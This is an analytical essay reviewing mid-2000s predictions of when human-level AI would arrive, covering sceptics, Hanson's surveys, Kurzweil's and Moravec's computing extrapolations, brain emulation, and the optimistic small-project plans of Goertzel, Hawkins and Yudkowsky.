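Kassan's main example of an attempt to give computers common sense was Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense facts. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, had predicted that by 1994 it would hold 30 to 50% of the knowledge people generally share and would add to it by reading, and that by 2001 its knowledge would match a human's in breadth and depth. Neither prediction came true. Lenat's main collaborator, R. V. Guha, left in 1994 and said the next year that people generally viewed Cyc as a failed project. This is good evidence that entering common sense by hand was much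 harder than Lenat expected, but it doesn't show how hard other methods would be.

Kassan's most persuasive argument was his reply to people who were waiting for faster computers. He said researchers would not know what to do with unlimited computing power, because "there aren't any programs". McCarthy would have agreed, but he inferred from this that the date was unknown. Kassan called the goal a mirage, which required some reason to think that nobody would ever find the programs.

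His reason was AI's fifty years of failure, which he contrasted with the fifty years after the Wright brothers' first flight, when people built jet airliners and broke the sound barrier. But this counts aviation's progress from 1903, when the Wrights had a machine that flew, and AI's from 1956, when the Dartmouth group had a proposal. The fair comparison is with the long period before 1903 when people tried to fly and failed. A sceptic in that period would have been right for a long time, until the Wrights flew.

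### Arguments that machines could never do it

Kassan also repeated an older objection, best known from the work of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Programmers tried to capture experts' skill by interviewing them and turning their answers into rules. But Kassan wrote that studies of experts had found that only beginners follow explicit rules. Experts recognise patterns and respond to them, often without noticing that they have made a decision. So a program built from rules would perform like a beginner.

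This was a good argument against the interview method, and it explains why many programs built that way disappointed their makers. But the conclusion that general intelligence would never come also requires the premise that a computer can use only rules that someone has stated. Programs that learned from examples already contradicted that premise in 2006. A computer running such a program still follows instructions, but they are instructions for adjusting and combining numbers, and the skill is stored in those numbers. This is closer to how Dreyfus and Kassan thought experts work than to what they criticised.

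René Descartes made a related mistake in the seventeenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes his argument that reason is a universal instrument, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each particular action. He concluded that no machine could have enough arrangements to act in all the situations of life as reason makes people act. The universal computer removed half of this difficulty because, as Turing pointed out in a passage that Nilsson showed to his students, one machine can do every job with different programs. But someone still had to write the programs, and a sceptic could make Descartes's argument about programs instead of parts. Nilsson's teachable system was meant to remove the need to write a program for each job, but in 2008 nobody had built one.

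McCarthy's 2007 article mentions two other objections that, if sound, would rule out every method. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, based one on proofs from the 1930s by Kurt Gödel and Turing that in some areas of mathematics no fixed procedure can solve every problem. People solve problems in those areas all the time, so Penrose concluded that they do something computers can't. But the theorems rule out only a guarantee of success, and McCarthy replied that people can't solve every such problem either.

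The other came from the philosopher John Searle, who held that the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine was incoherent. His best-known example is a man who gives good answers to questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Even if Searle was right that the man, and a computer like him, understands nothing, a machine could still do all the intellectual work that people do, which is what human-level AI means here. His argument may explain a "never" vote at Dartmouth, but it gives no reason to expect that machines would fail at any job.

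Nobody had proved Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's claim that computation was enough for intelligence. When Nilsson showed the claim to his students, he reminded them that it was "just a hypothesis".

Some people said "never" only because a task looked hard. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in July 2007 that no robot would ever brew coffee in a stranger's home, according to MIRI. The task is a good example of what machines could not do then, since it combines vision, handling objects and common sense in a place the programmer has never seen. Its difficulty in 2007 was a reason to think robots would not do it soon, but predicting that they never would requires an argument that also applies to robots a century later.

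### Hanson's way of measuring the distance

None of these writers had a numerical estimate of the rate of progress. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, began collecting estimates in 2012. He asked people with about twenty years' experience in a branch of AI what fraction of the distance from where their branch started to human-level ability it had covered in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he put his own answer at 5 to 10% for work on probability, and colleagues at a conference on that subject roughly agreed. He kept adding answers until 2017, and the years they describe include 2004 to 2008.

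The typical answer was 5 to 10%. In the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated), Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, and six other answers were 5% or 10%. Three researchers said about 1% or less, including one who worked on robots that grasp objects. The highest figure below human level was Claire Cardie's 20% for language. Boi Faltings said programs for constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, as in timetabling) had passed human ability twenty years earlier. Henry Kautz said they had been at human level then and had since gone beyond it.

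At a constant speed, a branch that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 5% needs 400. Since 20 of those years had already passed, 180 to 380 remained. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* did this calculation for the whole sample and got a median of 372 years from 2020, which corresponds to an answer of 5% given in 2012. Hanson said only that, at current rates, there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe many centuries.

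The result depends heavily on the assumption of constant speed. Suppose instead that progress speeds up steadily, so that each twenty-year period brings twice as much as the one before. A branch that covered a fraction *f* in the first period has covered *f* × (2ⁿ − 1) after *n* periods, and it arrives when this equals 1. The years left after the first period are then:

| Covered in the first 20 years | Years left at constant speed | Years left if speed doubles every 20 years |
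|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 113 |
| 5% | 380 | 68 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 |
| 20% | 80 | 32 |

With doubling, a typical answer from 2012 gives a date between about 2060 and 2080, rather than between 2190 and 2390. Hanson's respondents did not settle which column to use, since of the nine who commented on the speed of progress, four had seen it increase, three had seen no change and two had seen it fall.

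There is also reason to doubt that progress could continue at a constant speed for centuries. The 5% progress in the twenty years before Hanson's first interviews came with a roughly thousandfold increase in the computing power available to AI researchers. Another 380 years at that rate would require 19 more such increases, or a factor of 10⁵⁷, which is almost certainly physically impossible. Progress would therefore have to slow down when computers stopped improving, or each thousandfold increase would have to bring more than 5%. McCarthy thought that computing power was not what held the field back, and if he was right, this objection matters less.

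The answers Hanson collected also conflicted with surveys that asked researchers directly for a date. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that those surveys gave thirty or forty years, and suggested that Hanson's small sample might have come from slow branches of the field or from researchers who were hard to impress. In 2016 AI Impacts asked a larger group of machine learning researchers the fraction question. The 107 usable answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample, and 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating.

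Experience explains part of the gap. The median estimate was 142 years among those with at least twenty years in their branch, and 24 years among those with less than ten. The veterans may have had a better sense of how much work remained, or the newcomers may have arrived just as progress sped up. The survey included only eight veterans, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

McCarthy's position suggests a more basic problem with the question, which is that a researcher can't say a branch has come 5% of the way without knowing the full distance. He thought that some of the obstacles were still undiscovered, so 5% might be too high. But he also allowed that the remaining problems might "turn out to be automatic consequences" of some general method. In that case, a single discovery could finish many branches at once, and progress in separate branches would be a poor guide to when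 general intelligence would arrive.

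## The view that computing trends gave a date

McCarthy refused to give a date because nobody knew how far the field had to go. Other forecasters thought they could measure the distance, because the human brain is a working general intelligence and computers were approaching its processing power at a fairly steady rate. The best known was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on machines that read print and recognise speech. At Dartmouth in 2006, he said people could be confident that an AI would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. Many attendees disagreed.

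### How the calculation works

The method uses four numbers. *B* is the number of calculations per second that a computer must perform to do what a brain does. *C* is the number that a fixed sum, such as $1,000, buys today. *D* is the number of years it takes *C* to double, and *S* is the extra time for software once the hardware is ready. Human-level AI then arrives in the year

today + *D* × log₂(*B*/*C*) + *S*

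where log₂(*B*/*C*) is the number of times *C* must double to reach *B*.

The most influential estimate of *B* came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He started with the retina because it does a job that robot builders knew how to program. It detects edges and movement about ten million times a second, and in his experience a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to a billion (10⁹) instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this, so he estimated roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

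In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil added two estimates of the same kind. A program that located sounds as well as people do needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second. The brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which suggests 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸, which suggests 10¹⁵. To be cautious, Kurzweil used 10¹⁶.

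A $1,000 computer in 2005 performed a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. It fell short by a factor of about ten million, or 23 doublings. Kurzweil thought that the computing a dollar buys was doubling every year, which gives 2028. He also thought that the doubling time was slowly shrinking, which brought the date forward to 2025. Specialised chips and the idle time of computers on the internet could make computing cheaper still, so he settled on about 2020. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, which gives roughly 2030. He had already given the same two dates in 2001, in a reply quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*

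Kurzweil argued that his predicted date hardly depends on how accurately he estimated the brain's computation. If the brain needs 1,000 times more computation than he assumed, computers need ten more doublings, which takes ten years at one doubling a year. He put the delay at only eight years because he expected the doublings to speed up. The table compares his delays with those for a constant doubling time.

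| Brain needs more computation by a factor of | Kurzweil's delay | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 15 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | 21 years | 30 years | 45 years | 60 years |

This is a strength of the method, but the brain's computing power was very uncertain. AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ calculations per second. The extremes are 53 doublings apart, or about 80 years if each doubling takes 18 months.

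Kurzweil took the close agreement of his three estimates as a sign that they were about right. But all three came from parts of the nervous system that handle sight, sound or movement, so they are weak evidence about how much computation reasoning needs. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) gave a reason to think that extrapolating from the retina would not underestimate the computation needed. He reasoned that evolution had probably optimised a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought, so replacing a neuron in the cortex should if anything take less computation than replacing one in the retina. That is plausible, but nobody could check it without knowing what the cortex computes.

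### The dates other forecasters gave

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. By 2009 he thought progress had slowed. A home computer then ran about 10 billion instructions per second, a ten-thousandth of what he thought was needed to match the brain, and he expected closing the gap to take another 20 to 30 years. That moved the date to between 2029 and 2039, though he still expected robots to surpass human intelligence well before 2050. Grace (2015) knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with Moravec's earlier forecast.

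Bostrom, a philosopher, used two estimates of the brain's computing power. The low one was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second. The high one, roughly 10¹⁷, was based on about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such a machine.

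Supercomputers reached the low threshold on schedule. IBM designed Blue Gene/L, which was nearing completion when Kurzweil's book appeared, to perform 3.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. No human-level AI followed, but this does not refute Bostrom, who had said that the software would have to come from elsewhere. His prediction for the high threshold was less certain, because he trusted Moore's law (the regular doubling of what a chip can do) for only about fifteen years, until 2012.

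He added several postscripts to the essay in the following decade. In one he discussed a plan to simulate brain tissue in great detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200 times his high estimate, which would add eight to eleven years. In 2008 he explained that he had meant to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, not his overall judgement, and that he thought the chance of superintelligence by then was less than 50%. People who cite the essay as a forecast for the first third of the century therefore overstate what he believed.

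In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the name "singularity" to the point at which machines more intelligent than people make existing ways of predicting the future useless. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, in a passage quoted in *Anticipating the singularity* (2008). He relied mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. That trend could justify the early date, since computers before 2005 might have been too slow, but not the late one, because it can't be used to predict how long it will take to write the program.

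Kurzweil also used the word "singularity", but for a later event, which he put in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his calculation. Ten billion human brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second, would together perform 10²⁶. Kurzweil projected that in the early 2030s the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on new computers, which would together perform 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ calculations per second, at least as many as all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new computers would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. AI Impacts could not see why the turning point should come at a billion times the power of all human brains and not when computers first equaled them in the 2030s.

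The 2045 date also depends on much faster hardware progress than the Turing test date does. Even at the top of the range for the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy only 10²⁰ calculations per second. Reaching 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s would take 20 doublings in about 13 years, or one every eight months.

Many of these dates are close to the median answers in the surveys of AGI researchers, but Muehlhauser thought Moravec's and Kurzweil's well-known extrapolations may have influenced those answers.

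### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

The terms are much stricter than those of the contests that chatbots entered at the time. According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per interview. That makes 24 hours of conversation in a single trial. The people try to seem human, and every candidate may invent a life history. The computer must then meet two conditions:

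- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test harder, because a program that two judges narrowly accept as human still fails if they find most of the people more convincing. Kurzweil has held to this strict version. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he rejected the claim and said he expected such dubious announcements to continue for a long time, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

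Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a machine could not successfully imitate a person without a body, senses and feelings, because people constantly refer to what it is like to touch and smell things. Kurzweil planned for the machine to gain its knowledge by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody writes it down. A machine that had read a whole library would therefore still have gaps that a clever judge could find.

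He also doubted that the brain is a computer in the relevant sense. Scientists had earlier compared it to a telephone switchboard, and he expected them to drop the computer comparison too. Hormones regulate emotion and emotion affects thought, but researchers knew little about how, so Kurzweil could only assume that copying the brain's information processing would be enough.

Kapor's point about tacit knowledge is the stronger of the two, because it gives a specific reason why a particular plan would fail. But the judges see only text, so the machine needs only to write about coffee as people do, even if it has never smelled it. People who were born blind learn to talk sensibly about colour from what others say. In 2002 neither man could test how much tacit knowledge a reader can recover from enough text. The bet is still open, and in October 2025 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave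 Kurzweil's side an 85% chance, in answer to Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Kurzweil wanted scientists to work out the brain's methods and programmers to reuse them. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, examined a more literal plan to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Their roadmap came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what this would require.

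The plan needs no theory of intelligence, for the same reason that someone can copy a computer program without understanding it. The copy works if it has the same stored data and the same rules for changing them. For a brain, the data would be the shapes of the neurons and the position, size and type of every synapse. The rules would describe how each small part changes in response to the signals that reach it. A team with both could run the model without knowing why the cortex is structured as it is, or how the parts together produce thought.

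If this is right, it avoids McCarthy's objection that nobody can date an unknown number of discoveries. Sandberg and Bostrom said that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of how far away success was. They counted a copy as successful if it behaved as the original might have. It didn't have to match the original's every action, because brains contain random noise and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two perfect copies would soon behave differently.

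The team still has to decide how much detail to copy. Someone who imitates an old computer in software reproduces its memory and processor but not the voltages in its wires, because the voltages don't affect the result. Nobody knew which features of a brain could be left out in the same way. Leaving out detail greatly reduces the computing power a model needs, but its builders must then understand more about what the omitted parts do.

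The workshop's participants thought three levels of detail most plausible. The roadmap's computing estimates for them differ by a factor of ten million:

| Level | What the model represents | Calculations per second | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Neurons that send pulses to one another | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical activity within each neuron as well | 10²² | 2033 |
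| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | About 2044 |

The dates assume that computers keep improving at their past rate. An increase from 10¹⁸ in 2019 to 10²² in 2033 implies a doubling about every 13 months, and the same rate gives 2044 for 10²⁵. For human-level AI, Kurzweil used a hundredth of the lowest figure, because he thought a program could do a brain region's job without imitating each neuron. He used 10¹⁹ for copying an individual person.

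These dates are only for computers, and a team also needs the scan and the rules. The complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to reproduce much of its behaviour, which showed how much the rules matter. Scanning was also far behind computing. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the cost at $200–300 million for the images, from 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and another $7–21 billion for people to correct errors in tracing the connections. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. Computing was not the slowest part of the work, so the computing trend was a poor guide to when anyone would emulate a human brain.

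Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged how speculative this was. They called the roadmap a first draft and thought anyone proposing such a technology should list its untested assumptions and design experiments to check them.

### Where the program would come from

Kassan raised the standard objection that a fast computer still needs a program. Kurzweil accepted this, writing that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". The disagreement was therefore mostly about *S*, the time for software, which was the number with the least evidence behind it. Muehlhauser wrote that every such allowance he had seen seemed to come from the forecaster's intuition. He noted that computers had probably had the power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy outdoors and built a home with others.

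General intelligence could even arrive before the hardware date, because a clever enough program might need much less computation than a brain does, as McCarthy believed.

Kurzweil answered that brain science would supply the design. He observed that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objected that he never expressed this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so the argument does not show that the software would be ready in time. Having data about a brain also does not guarantee understanding it, as the worm shows.

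Bostrom's approach required less knowledge of the brain. He argued that a machine could learn as a child does if it had the brain's learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a rich supply of sights and sounds, which cameras and microphones could already provide. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that scientists were not far from finding them. The initial structure worried him more, since each mental ability might depend on its own complicated inborn wiring.

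Kurzweil argued that the size of the human genome limits how complicated that wiring can be. The genome compresses to at most 100 million bytes, or about 10⁹ bits, whereas he estimated that describing the connections in an adult brain would take 10¹⁸ bits. The genes therefore can't specify each connection, and most of the detail must arise as the brain grows and learns. This is a good reply to Kassan, who had assumed a line of code for every synapse. It shows that a compact design exists, at least for something that grows in a body, but a short design can still be very hard to find.

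The other answer was that cheap computing would make the program easier to find. Moravec argued that AI programs improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines. The power available to a single AI or robotics program had risen from 30 million instructions per second in 1994 to 500 million in 1998, and programs had begun to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Faster machines let researchers try methods that had been too slow, and could let a computer test many designs by itself. But methods also improved over those years, so the record does not show how much of the progress came from speed alone.

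Such a search could need far more computing than the method allows for, because *B* is the power needed to run one finished mind. Suppose a computer had to try a million designs, running each for as long as a child takes to learn. To finish in the time one design takes on brain-scale hardware, it would need a million times the power, which is 20 more doublings, or 20 to 30 years at the rates Bostrom used. Researchers could shorten the search by testing smaller systems first and dropping bad designs early, but nobody in 2005 knew by how much.

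## The view that a small project with the right design could succeed soon

In the mid-2000s a few people believed they had the right design for a general intelligence, or could work it out, and so would not have to search through a million designs. They agreed with McCarthy that the field lacked ideas, but thought a small team could supply them within ten or twenty years.

### The claim that hardly anyone had tried

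When critics cited AI's fifty years of failure, these researchers replied that hardly any of that work had aimed at general intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin opened their 2007 collection with Marvin Minsky's remark that "no one has tried to make a thinking machine". If Minsky was right, the failure of chess programs to become generally intelligent is weak evidence of how long a direct attempt would take.

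In a talk, Goertzel (2007) estimated that out of 2,000 people at an AI conference, at least 50 were interested in talking about human-level general intelligence. He counted this as progress, because five years earlier the main conferences had held no sessions on the subject. In May 2006 he and Bruce Klein had organised a workshop that brought together futurists and researchers from universities and companies, including IBM. He found that many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. He thought one moderately impressive result would bring many of them into the field.

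Minsky's remark was an exaggeration, though. Adams and colleagues, who included Goertzel, wrote that general intelligence was arguably the goal of the field's founders, and that a steady stream of researchers had pursued it since. Goertzel had made a serious attempt himself. In *What would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) recalled that his earlier company, Webmind, had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. Direct attempts were rare, but their failure is better evidence about the difficulty of the problem than anything that happened in computer chess.

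Goertzel blamed most of the earlier failures on wrong concepts. He told Norm Nason in the interview *Ben Goertzel* (2007) that neither slow hardware nor lack of money was the main cause. Unlike Brachman, he doubted that researchers could reach AGI by solving many small problems and combining the solutions, because he thought narrow AI and AGI were qualitatively different problems. His own approach also combined components, but he thought a designer had to plan from the start how they would help each other.

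### How Novamente was meant to work

Novamente was Goertzel's attempt to do this. He had been refining the design since about 1996, and his team began writing the software in 2001. It had three main methods for thinking and learning:

- *Probabilistic Logic Networks* drew conclusions from statements that were only probably true.
- *MOSES* wrote small computer programs to meet a given specification. It kept a population of candidate programs and used probability to guide their evolution toward better ones.
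- *Economic attention allocation* decided which pieces of knowledge and which procedures deserved the computer's time at each moment.

Goertzel told Nason that each method could in principle produce a thinking machine on its own, but in practice would need far too much computing. If the logic engine can draw 20 different inferences at each step and a problem takes six steps, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible chains of inference. If another part of the system can rule out all but three inferences at each step, only 729 chains remain. In Novamente, MOSES was supposed to help the logic engine discard unpromising chains in this way, and each method would pass on sub-problems that another could solve with less computing.

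Discarding chains saves computing, but if the system rules out a necessary step, it will never find the answer. Programmers could already write good rules for discarding moves in chess, but Novamente had to learn such rules for any subject. Goertzel said he had explained how it would do this in a 350-page manuscript, which he was considering keeping secret, and that his conference papers did not tell the whole story. Other researchers therefore had little chance to check the most important part of the design.

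Novamente was also supposed to form its own concepts. Goertzel (2007) gave the example of a system with separate memory entries for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry". If the system keeps using these entries together, it creates a new entry for cat-related things, which it can then reason about. Goertzel hoped that the system would form a concept of itself in the same way, by finding and storing patterns in its own behaviour. He thought that this feedback could produce reflective awareness. Grouping entries that occur together is a well-defined programming task, but getting from there to a self is a large step, and he had no working example.

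The last part of the plan was teaching. Novamente controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world built on a video game engine, and a human teacher controlled a second figure and could chat with the system. The early lessons were playing fetch and remembering that a hidden object still exists. Goertzel planned to take the system through stages like those the psychologist Jean Piaget described in children, from infancy to abstract reasoning, and then to full understanding of itself. Later he wanted to put it in an online world such as Second Life, where millions of people might teach it. In early 2007, Novamente was still at the infant stage.

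### Ten years, if people really tried

Goertzel gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". According to The New Atlantis (2009), he said at a conference in 2009 that he now had seven years left, and that the original figure had been ten years "if we really tried".

His other forecasts from the period had similar conditions. Goertzel (2007) suggested that computer scientists could quite possibly build a powerful AGI by 2020 if there were a concerted effort to fund the work. He thought Novamente could do it in five years if it had enough money and everything went right. In October 2007 he told Nason that a singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity" and that one by 2020 should be achievable with a concerted focus.

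He reasoned that computer scientists could start at once from what psychologists already knew, whereas a project that imitated the brain would have to wait for neuroscientists, who did not understand higher thought at all. He guessed that imitating the brain would take until around 2040. He admitted that his own route was riskier, since copying a brain would almost certainly work in the end, but "maybe we're not smart enough" to design a mind. He also said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft couldn't tell how long the next version of Windows would take.

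His most concrete estimate was for the first stage, and it shows how much the dates depended on money. He thought that a complete artificial infant needed seven to ten person-years of programming and testing, and that his team could finish it in about a year with a bit more funding. But Novamente had only three full-time people, who would have needed two to three and a half years. The infant would then still have to get through every later stage, and he had no similar estimate of the work for those.

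Novamente never got the funding Goertzel wanted, so the absence of AGI in 2016 does not refute his conditional ten-year claim. His progress reports are better evidence. In early 2007 he said that the team had built maybe 40% of Novamente, and in October 2010 he again said that maybe 40% of the design existed. Both figures are rough, and he added that the answer depended on how one measured it, but they suggest that at that rate the project would have taken more than ten years to complete.

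Goertzel explained that his team had mostly chosen which parts to build according to what its commercial projects needed. He also pointed out that 40% of a brain does not do 40% of what a brain does. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it also means the working parts could not show whether the design was right. Money had not been enough at Webmind, where one year of the research team's work amounted to 45 person-years, several times his estimate for the artificial infant. He said part of the value of that work was learning what not to do.

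Novamente's results were modest. *A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (2008) describes simplified versions of the system that controlled characters in virtual worlds. Teachers used imitation, rewards and correction to train the characters to do simple tricks. Full conversation was only proposed as later work. Goertzel continued the work in an open-source project, OpenCog, and dates his chairmanship of the OpenCog Foundation from 2008 (Goertzel, 2021). A later version is called OpenCog Hyperon. According to IFLScience's *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*, Goertzel came to think that language models could be one component of an AGI but would not become one by themselves.

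### Hawkins and the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot pocket computer, thought researchers should look to the brain for the design of AI, and he set out a theory of how the brain works in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). According to Kassan, newspapers across the United States reported in March 2005 that Hawkins had founded a company, Numenta, to build human-level AI from brain research.

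The theory starts from the observation that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a similar structure everywhere, although some areas handle sight and others hearing or language. Hawkins inferred that every area uses the same learning method. In his account, each area remembers sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next, as a listener expects the next note of a familiar tune.

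The areas form a hierarchy. When someone reads, a low area might recognise the strokes that make up a letter and pass only the letter upward, while higher areas recognise words and sentences. Higher areas also send predictions down, so a reader who expects a certain word can recognise it even in smudged print. When an input doesn't match the prediction, the low area passes the mismatch up until a higher area can make sense of it. On this view, understanding something largely consists of predicting it correctly.

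If Hawkins was right, the task was much smaller than it looked. A team would need to find one method, give it artificial senses and let it learn, rather than write separate programs for vision, speech and planning or model every neuron.

Hawkins and Goertzel were both optimists, but each doubted an assumption behind the other's plan. Goertzel thought nobody knew enough about the brain to use it as a guide, while Hawkins thought a designer who ignored the brain would miss what intelligence is. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for an early date than it seems, because neither endorsed the other's reason for optimism.

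Kassan objected that the plan was not new, since Alan Turing had suggested in 1948 building a machine with senses that could roam the countryside and learn. Kassan also argued that neuroscience had no unifying theory, so nobody knew what to build. In thirty years the estimated number of neurons in the brain had risen from between three and ten billion to 100 billion. Scientists had long assumed that glial cells, which outnumber neurons nine to one, only held the brain together, but in 2004 they reported that this was wrong.

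These revisions are a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy a brain. They matter less to Hawkins's argument, since a learning method could be the same whether the brain has ten billion neurons or 100 billion. The weak point in his case was that he inferred the method from the brain's structure. Similar wiring across the cortex is good evidence that one method does many jobs, but it doesn't show that Hawkins had found that method. To show that, Numenta would have needed a program that learned several unrelated skills in the way he described, and the newly founded company didn't have one.

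### The Singularity Institute's seed AI

The earliest dates came from the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Its plan was to build a seed AI, a program designed to improve its own design. People would write a first version that was not very intelligent but could understand and rewrite its own code. That version would write a better one, which would write a better one still. The programmers would only have to reach the point at which the program could take over, which is why a small team might be enough. (The plan also implied that intelligence might jump suddenly after that point.)

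In October 2000 the institute published its best guess that its AI would surpass human intelligence "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It said on the same website that the date depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky had been more cautious in 1999, when he told a mailing list that the most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020 and the most optimistic date for his own project was 2006.

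He was in a hurry because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules, before 2015. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less and thought a friendly superintelligence could prevent the disaster. This was a reason to start early, but it was not evidence that the work would succeed soon.

The institute planned to study each function of the human mind until it had a complete blueprint. Its website rejected the idea that general intelligence would appear if researchers added enough data or computing power, or that it followed from one simple principle. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided general intelligence into five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and described it as a complex system of specialised processes that depend on one another. If he was right, the institute had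 an enormous amount to work out, and it is hard to see why eight or ten years would be enough.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gave up this plan in late 2002. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he explained that he had looked back at his 1997 proposals and asked what such a program would have done. He concluded that, as far as the proposals made sense at all, the result would have been a catastrophe. He had argued for going ahead without complete knowledge, which he now compared to stepping on ground that might contain a landmine. One serious mistake with a superintelligent program could kill everyone, so he decided not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

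He also concluded that he did not yet know how to do it. Between 2005 and 2007 he and a few colleagues worked on mathematical questions instead, such as how a program can reason about itself and make decisions while doing so. They published almost none of this work, partly because they did not want to speed up AGI before they had made similar progress on safety.

His change of mind is only weak evidence that AGI was far away. He had raised the standard from a working AGI to one that was also known to be safe, which would naturally take longer. But he had been one of the most confident people in the field, and when he examined his own design closely, he decided it was hardly coherent. That is a good reason to distrust other designs that people were confident in but had not examined as closely.

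Yudkowsky also described a pressure that would have led AGI projects to predict success too early. He wrote that people in that community respected someone who had code or was ready to write it once funding came, and that anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" immediately lost status. If this is accurate, researchers with doubts had a reason to keep quiet, and most public forecasts came from those without doubts. This is one participant's account, and he was defending his own decision to stop.

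Not everyone at the institute had stopped. Goertzel, its director of research in 2007, told Nason that "we got the AGI design right". He was also discussing a joint open-source project with the institute, which became OpenCog.

### Legg's measure and his forecast

Shane Legg, who completed his doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, objected to Yudkowsky's new position in a comment under the essay. He thought that anyone working on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a project that insisted on safety first would probably be beaten to AGI by others.

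Legg had worked on a more basic problem with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who studied the mathematics of ideal decision-making. Researchers who wanted to build general intelligence had no exact definition of it. Legg and Hutter proposed that intelligence measures how well an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a formula:

intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

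The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and that gives the agent rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) measures how complicated the environment is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

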